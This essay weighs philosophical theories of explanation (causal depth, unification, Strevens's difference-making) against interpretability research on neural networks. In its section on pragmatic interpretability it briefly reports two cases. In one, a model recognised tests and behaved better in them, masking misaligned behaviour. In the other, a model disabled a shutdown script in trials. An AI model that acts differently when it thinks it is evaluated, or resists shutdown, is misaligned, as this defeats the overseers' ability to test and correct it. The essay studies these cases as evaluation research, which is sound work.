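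Their opening example is the dispute between Chughtai's and Stander's teams over networks that combine shuffles of cards. The later account by Wu and colleagues also explained which representations such networks learn most often. Because that fact lay outside the original dispute, explaining it would count in the account's favour in a ranking by virtues. But neither of the original teams had proposed the account that did best, and a ranking can only compare explanations that somebody has thought of.

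*Dead Salmons* objects that explanatory virtues don't always favour one explanation, as when a network has two identical routes to an answer, and recommends reporting all the surviving explanations. This limits what ranking explanations can achieve, but ranking is still useful because even when the top explanations tie, we can eliminate those below them.

A more serious worry is that Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanatory virtues as reliable signs of truth, not just as conveniences. Whether simplicity is a reliable sign depends on what networks are like. If Freeborn is right that training tends to produce patchworks, the simplest explanation that passes the causal test may often be neater than the actual mechanism. For example, someone explaining how a language model adds 27 and 64 might wrongly prefer a single rule about positions on a circle to dozens of narrow heuristics. Weighing simplicity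 against accuracy helps only if the tests include sums for which the two explanations give different predictions.

### Depth as the range of changes an explanation survives

Hitchcock and Woodward offer a way to grade explanations without adding unification as a second standard. A generalisation must hold under some interventions on its variables to explain anything, and it explains more deeply if it holds under a wider range of changes.

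Their simplest example is a formula for the height of a plant:

height = *a*₁ × water + *a*₂ × fertiliser + error

The formula explains a little, because moderate changes to the water or fertiliser change the plant's height roughly as it predicts. But it fails if a gardener gives the plant a whole season's water on the last day. A theory of how plants grow would be deeper because it would cover that case too.

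The most important way to gain depth is to turn a background condition into a variable. By Galileo's law of free fall, *h* = 4.9*t*², a stone dropped from 4.9 metres lands after one second. The law holds for other modest heights on Earth, but not on Mars. Newton's laws give the time as

*t* = √(2*hR*²/*GM*)

for heights that are small compared with the planet's radius *R*, where *M* is its mass and *G* is a constant. The same stone would take about 1.6 seconds on Mars. Newton's laws also show why the number in Galileo's law is 4.9, since it would change if the Earth's mass or radius did. In the same way, an account of name prediction that includes how often each name occurs is deeper than one that applies only when exactly one name is repeated.

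This kind of generality differs from covering more objects. If we join Galileo's law to the gas laws with an "and", the result covers both stones and gases, but we learn nothing more about why the stone took a second to fall. Kitcher could answer that this is two patterns, not one, but Hitchcock and Woodward offer a case that is harder for him. In it, one neural circuit occurs in snails, humans and many animals in between, and another occurs in only one species of snail. The generalisations about both circuits might hold under exactly the same interventions. Kitcher's account seems to make the explanation of the common circuit deeper just because more animals have it, which Hitchcock and Woodward find unintuitive. By the same reasoning, learning that a thousand other models contain induction heads doesn't deepen the explanation of how one model repeated a phone number.

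They also find a dilemma in Kitcher's account over whether a derivation still explains when another unifies more. If it does, only less deeply, then a man's contraceptive pills help to explain why he doesn't become pregnant. If it doesn't, then Galileo's law explains nothing, because Newton's laws unify more. Kitcher needs the second option to deny that a flagpole's shadow explains its height. Erasmus and Brunet's more generous reading of him takes the first, so it faces the problem with the pills.

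Requiring depth also rules out explanations that fit only by luck. The formula *h* + (*h* − 1)(*h* − 2)(*h* − 3) = 4.9*t*² agrees with Galileo's law at heights of one, two and three metres, and at no other height. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that such a formula explains anything, because it fails for heights arbitrarily close to the actual one. An explanation of a network that works only on the prompts in its test set has much the same defect.

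On its own, though, Hitchcock and Woodward's measure favours a complete trace of the network's arithmetic, which holds for every input and every change to the weights. They also accept that depth has several dimensions, which can conflict with one another and with accuracy, so their account doesn't always give a single ranking either. For example, the crude plant formula might predict heights in one garden better than the theory of growth does.

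### Removing what made no difference

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposes an answer to the problem of the complete trace in a 2004 article and a book, *Depth* (2008). He starts from a full causal story, written as premises from which the outcome follows. He then removes premises, or makes them less specific, for as long as the outcome still follows. On his account, whatever is left is what made the difference to the outcome. According to the review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he means this as a contribution to the theory of causation as well as of explanation.

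Suppose "Anna" leads "Tom" by 3 logits. One head contributes 2.4, another contributes 0.9, and the rest of the network subtracts 0.3. To derive that "Anna" came out ahead, it is enough that the first head contributed at least 2 and that everything else together subtracted no more than 1. The derivation doesn't need a separate premise about the second head, or the exact values of nearly all the weights. The remaining premises would be true of many other sentences, and perhaps of other models. On this account, unification is a by-product of leaving out what made no difference. AcaWiki's *The Causal and Unification Accounts of Explanation Unified*, a summary of the 2004 article, describes the result as closer to the causal account than a hybrid would be.

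Redundancy is a problem here too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* discusses a case in which Billy shatters a bottle with a stone, but Suzy's throw would have shattered it if his had not. If we remove Billy's throw from the premises, the shattering still seems to follow from Suzy's. Backup attention heads raise the same worry. One could reply that the explanation must describe what actually happened, and that a dormant backup did not supply the name on this run. But if two routes are both fully active, we can remove either one and keep the outcome, so the resulting explanation depends on which we try to remove first.

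Removing detail from an explanation can also go too far. "Something in the network raised 'Anna' by at least 2, and the rest took away no more than 1" still yields the outcome, but it is almost empty. Strevens therefore requires the premises to describe a single kind of process. According to the encyclopedia, too, a generalisation that covers very different processes is an incomplete explanation without an account of why it holds for all of them. For instance, a claim that covers both clock and pizza networks should come with an explanation of why both methods give the right sum.

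Somebody has to judge which processes are alike. Kitcher needed such a judgement to exclude the flagpole's shadow, and researchers need one to restrict the maps in causal abstraction. Strevens brings difference-making and unification closer together, but his account still relies on a notion of similarity that interventions alone don't supply.

Schurz (2015), in *Causality and Unification*, also tries to reconcile the two accounts by considering how causes unify statistical regularities. Air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather. These two causal links account for three correlations, because the correlation between barometer and storm follows from the other two. This is a good reason to expect causal explanations to unify, but not a reason to think that whatever unifies is causal.

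### Explanations of what training produces

If the two standards were one, that standard should also cover explanations of why training produces certain kinds of network. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish two kinds of explanation that are easy to confuse. We can give an etiological explanation of why a kidney regulates the concentration of blood plasma, by describing how kidneys develop and evolved, or a constitutive one, by describing what the kidney's parts do now.

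A law can help explain a particular event without explaining the regularity it describes. If someone heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops, the ideal gas law helps explain why it popped. But the law cannot explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that fact more precisely. Similarly, scaling laws can explain one model's loss but not why the laws themselves hold.

Hitchcock and Woodward's measure of depth works well for the parts of a training history that engineers can change, such as the learning rate. Strevens's procedure also works when most random starting weights lead to the same result, because it then removes the particular weights from the explanation. The explanation has to include the starting weights when they determine which representation the network learns.

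Some explanations of training also depend on mathematics. Networks that combine shuffles of five cards apparently favour one representation over another because it needs a smaller set of points. A researcher can train a network on four cards instead of five, but nobody can intervene on how many points a representation of five-card shuffles requires. Hitchcock and Woodward consider a similar argument, that planetary orbits are stable because space has three dimensions. They suggest that it may be a non-causal explanation, which answers a what-if question without describing an intervention, and they leave such explanations outside their theory. Their measure therefore covers only part of what a theory of training must explain.

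### Letting the question set the standard

Interpretability results may not need to meet a single standard. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, point out that Salmon, a leading defender of causal explanation, recognised unifying explanations as a second type. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue for a similar pluralism about networks and reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts.

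Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the correct level. They may treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity in one explanation and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should judge decompositions in the same way, by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, a larger feature dictionary needn't be a failure because it splits a "bank" feature in two. Someone who wants to alter what a model writes about investment banks needs the finer division, while someone sorting documents by broad topic may not.

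Pluralism could let researchers excuse any result by choosing the standard after seeing it. A researcher could say that a feature was only meant to describe the activations if it fails to steer the model, or that it was meant for steering if it describes them badly.

*Dead Salmons* has a partial answer. Its authors agree that the purpose comes first, but they want researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what forms the explanation may take and how to measure its errors. Those choices turn the search for the best explanation into an objective problem, which is to find the explanation *e* with the smallest

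*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* measures the size of the error. Suppose one circuit gives wrong predictions for 10% of ablations on familiar sentences and 60% on new ones, while a second gives wrong predictions for 30% of each. The first is better if the task covers only familiar sentences. If it gives both kinds equal weight, the first has an average error of 35% and the second 30%, so the second is better. Two researchers could disagree about which circuit they want without disagreeing about any fact.

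A researcher can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. If several explanations answer every question exactly, they will all still do so when she drops some of the questions, and other explanations may then qualify too. For example, if she asks only about the ordinary outputs of the network that adds three numbers, every correct way of adding them qualifies as an explanation.

A researcher can still choose the task on which her preferred explanation does best. *Dead Salmons* requires only that she report her choice. That seems too weak when she has tried many tasks and reports only the one that worked. Fixing the question in advance, as Mahale did by registering the analysis plan, would give pluralism some of the discipline its critics say it lacks.

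### Judging results by their use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely set aside the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. Its paper *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) proposes judging research by progress on a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a goal concerning future ones.

Its main example, which Nanda (2025) also used in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what its developers intend), the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction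 from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had partly repaired an evaluation that no longer worked, with only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

The team's own experience also supports the approach. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and thinks in hindsight that it learned little from making their reconstructions more accurate, because nobody knew how accurate they needed to be. It learned far more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that classifiers built from sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The team now thinks that even attempts at complete reverse-engineering should be judged by what they achieve on tasks.

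A useful explanation may not require looking inside a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes tests in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed a few words of the prompt to make clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied, which is difference-making evidence for their explanation.

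Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if there is some reason to expect it to carry over to the real goal. The evidence has to rule out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. This detector would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

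*Dead Salmons* adds that a test of usefulness without a control can produce false findings, as any other test can. Subtracting a direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have made the model behave worse simply by disrupting it. The DeepMind team recognises this difficulty. To check this, one would need to know how much the rate rises after subtracting an unrelated direction of the same length.

Some commenters on the post had the opposite complaint. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, so demanding a route to impact may discourage the most important science. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity. It also counts a correct, falsifiable prediction as success on a proxy task, which brings its standard close to fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat usefulness on later tasks as one kind of fruitfulness.

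Usefulness is therefore a sensible way to decide whether a line of research deserves more effort, but it is weaker evidence that an explanation is true. The direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be useful even if "recognising a test" describes it poorly, and the description matters to anyone who wants to repeat the procedure on a different model.

### Three questions about a mislabelled apple

CLIP is a network that learned to predict which text went with which image on the internet. Kästner and Crook recount how researchers fooled it with a written label. When they stuck the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone.

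*Why did the model give this answer?* An answer to this question should cite a difference-maker and state the contrast. If removing the label changes the answer back to "apple", then the label explains why CLIP chose "phone" rather than "apple" for this picture. The explanation would be just as good if this were the only picture CLIP had ever misclassified, so it doesn't have to unify anything. Joshi and colleagues' requirements apply in full, and Strevens's procedure helps to leave out irrelevant details such as the exact shade of the paper. To find out how the label had its effect, a researcher would patch CLIP's components using the pictures with and without it. A general theory of image classifiers might suggest what to test, but it can't replace the tests.

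An explanation meant to predict whether the behaviour will recur on new inputs needs depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it must still hold when the object, the word and the lighting change. Kästner and Crook point out that highlighting the label doesn't explain why CLIP relied on it, and that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed the weakness. Researchers who examined CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labelled objects. Unification within the model helps because a single mechanism behind many mistakes suggests which other inputs to try.

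The explanation still has to succeed on those inputs. If it correctly predicts 20 new cases out of 20, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that figure applies only to inputs from the same source as the 20. Kästner and Crook imagine a system with a similar weakness scanning for weapons at an airport, where people would have a reason to look for untested inputs. The pragmatists are right to insist that tests in such a case resemble the eventual use.

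To answer *Why do models of this kind behave so?*, researchers have to apply both standards to training as well as to finished networks. Pointing to the neurons in CLIP isn't enough, because they are part of what needs explaining. One hypothesis is that learning from images paired with text leads a model to treat a written word as good evidence of what a picture shows. To test it, researchers could train otherwise identical models on the same images with fixed categories instead of text, and see whether written labels still fool them. A difference would show that the text mattered for that design and set of images. To extend the claim to models of this kind in general, researchers would have to find the same pattern in models of other sizes and designs. If labels fooled different models for different reasons, each group of models would need its own explanation.
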